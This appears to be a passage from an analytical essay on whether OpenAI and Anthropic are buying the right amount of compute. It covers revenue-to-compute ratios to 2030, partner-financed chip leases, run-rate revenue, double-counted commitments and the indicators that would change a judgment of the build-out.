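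According to 鲍 (2026), in *OpenAI预计2030年前累计烧钱逾2780亿美元，同期营收目标达3500亿*, OpenAI's revenue for the five years should total about $840 billion. Steady growth from $36 billion to $350 billion would bring in less, so OpenAI must expect much of the growth to come early. Adding the projected cash burn of $278 billion gives total spending of about $1.1 trillion, or $1.30 for each dollar spent on compute. To break even in 2030 at that ratio, OpenAI would have to keep its compute bill below about $270 billion, which would pay for 18 to 27 GW.

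The result is sensitive to the assumptions:

| OpenAI in 2030 | Compute cost | Revenue-to-compute ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 30 GW all year | $300–450 billion | 0.8–1.2 |
| Capacity grows from 20 to 30 GW during the year | $250–375 billion | 0.9–1.4 |
| 20 GW all year is enough, because chips and software improve | $200–300 billion | 1.2–1.8 |
| 30 GW all year, but revenue arrives a year late ($198 billion) | $300–450 billion | 0.4–0.7 |

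Partners' financing would change the timing of OpenAI's payments more than their total. Building 30 GW would cost about $1.1 trillion up front, which OpenAI can't pay. If partners pay it, OpenAI owes them rent instead. The $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt is already a rental price, so subtracting the partners' money from it would count their help twice. Strong backers can lower the rent. A five-year loan of $38 billion costs about $0.7 billion a year less at 5.75% than at 8.5%, the two main rates on Anthropic's chip leases. Across 30 GW, that saves about $20 billion a year, which isn't enough to close a gap of $100 billion.

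Falling costs could help more. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, a dollar will buy nearly five times as much computing in 2030 as in 2026. But the cost per gigawatt has hardly changed as chips have improved, so OpenAI would save money only by needing fewer gigawatts. If it filled all 30 GW, it would need customers to pay for the extra work, probably at a lower price per unit.

OpenAI also has to stay funded until 2030. 鲍 reports that at OpenAI's current pace of spending, the $122 billion it raised in March could run out as early as 2028. It would then have to raise more before anyone could observe most of the revenue meant to justify the plan.

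### Common errors

Many people confuse run-rate revenue with revenue already recorded. Anthropic calculates its run-rate by multiplying its last 28 days of sales by 13, according to Evans (2026), so one unusual month counts thirteen times. Sacra estimates that the run-rate reached $80 billion at the end of October, while Anthropic recorded about $35 billion in revenue in the year to September. Both figures can be accurate for a company growing this fast. If revenue grows steadily by a factor of *g* a year, the past year's revenue is (1 − 1/*g*)/ln *g* of the current run-rate, or 61% for threefold growth and 39% for tenfold growth. The run-rate is a better comparison than past revenue for next year's compute bill, but it is still a forecast that assumes customers will neither leave nor buy more.

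People also add up commitments that have different terms. Within three days of Anthropic's first filing, Kahn counted at least $475 billion of cloud purchases and up to $750 billion with chip leases, Tully counted $630 billion in seven contracts, and Mowshowitz arrived at roughly $800 billion, all from the same prospectus. A $100 billion commitment costs $20 billion a year over five years but less than $7 billion a year over fifteen, so payments should be compared year by year. Adding totals from different companies can also count the same money several times. For example, Anthropic's rent for its Google chips, the debt of the company that bought them and Broadcom's guarantee all depend on the same payments.

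A lab's spending on compute is easy to miss when its partners buy the equipment. Anthropic had positive free cash flow of about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026, by Tully's calculation, partly because it bought so little equipment. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes the roughly $36 billion chip deal as intended to stay off Anthropic's balance sheet. If Anthropic had bought those chips itself in that half, its free cash flow would have been about −$32 billion, with the same machines and a similar need for customers. Anthropic also warns, 吕 reports, that some partners need outside financing to build its capacity, so tighter lending could delay the machines or make them more expensive. An outsider should therefore add up the rent the lab will owe as a result of its partners' spending, and check whether the partners have their own money.

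The hardest error to avoid is judging a decision by its outcome. In the earlier newsvendor example, a lab that ordered twice its median forecast earned a third as much on average as a lab that ordered the median. But if demand turned out to be twice the forecast, the first lab made $200 billion and the second made $100 billion, so anyone who saw only that year would praise the policy that earns less on average.

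The fair test is whether the order suited the forecast, margins and reserves the lab had when it signed. Public accounts disagree about Anthropic's forecast. Its 2026 budget reportedly assumed at most fourfold growth, while Analytics Drift reports that Amodei said the company had planned for tenfold. Revenue grew at an 80-fold annualized rate in the first quarter, which means it roughly tripled in three months. Tenfold annual growth would have meant a 1.8-fold rise, so revenue ended the quarter at about 1.7 times the tenfold plan, not eight times. A careful lab could have missed by that much.

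A lab that always orders the right amount of compute for its forecast can still fail if its forecasts are usually too high. A long record of forecasts helps separate bad luck from bad judgment, so investors have reason to ask labs for past projections as well as new ones.

### Observations that should change a judgment

The thresholds below are rough, and most follow from the calculations above:

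| What to watch | Favors ordering early and most | Favors ordering less | Suggests the whole build-out is too large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue-to-compute ratio as the 2027 machines arrive | stays above 1.8 | drops below 1.5 at one lab, then recovers | stays below 1.5 at several labs for a year or more |
| Use after a one-third price cut | rises more than 85% within months | rises that much, but a year or two later | rises less than 50%, so revenue falls |
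| Rent for older chips | steady or rising | falls up to 20% a year | falls 30% a year or more |
| Short-term compute | costs 50% more than long contracts, or isn't available | costs about the same as long contracts | costs less than long contracts |
| Customers turned away in a shortage | a quarter or more never return | most return when capacity arrives | few were waiting |
| OpenAI's revenue in 2027 | above $105 billion | reaches $105 billion in 2028 | far below it, with rivals also stalling |

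*OpenAI Revenue Projection Reaches $105 Billion by 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports unverified projections that OpenAI will have $105 billion in revenue in 2027 and burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. Revenue would then have to grow about 50% a year to reach $350 billion in 2030.

A revenue miss at OpenAI alone could just mean that its customers had moved to rivals, so the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is more informative. By Cahn's measure, the industry needs about $1 trillion of revenue in 2027. If the two labs still use a fifth of the compute, their share is $200 billion, up from about $120 billion a year now. Their share of the world's chips is growing, so they would need more than that. Combined revenue below $200 billion would support the critics, especially if rents were also falling.

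Late demand and missing demand look alike at first because both leave machines idle, but they respond differently to falling prices. If companies are just slow to adopt AI, lower prices should bring in new customers over a year or two, and the lab's main problem is surviving until then. If use barely rises as prices fall, waiting won't help. A lender therefore needs to watch both use and cash, because a lab with one year of cash can fail even if its customers would arrive in two.
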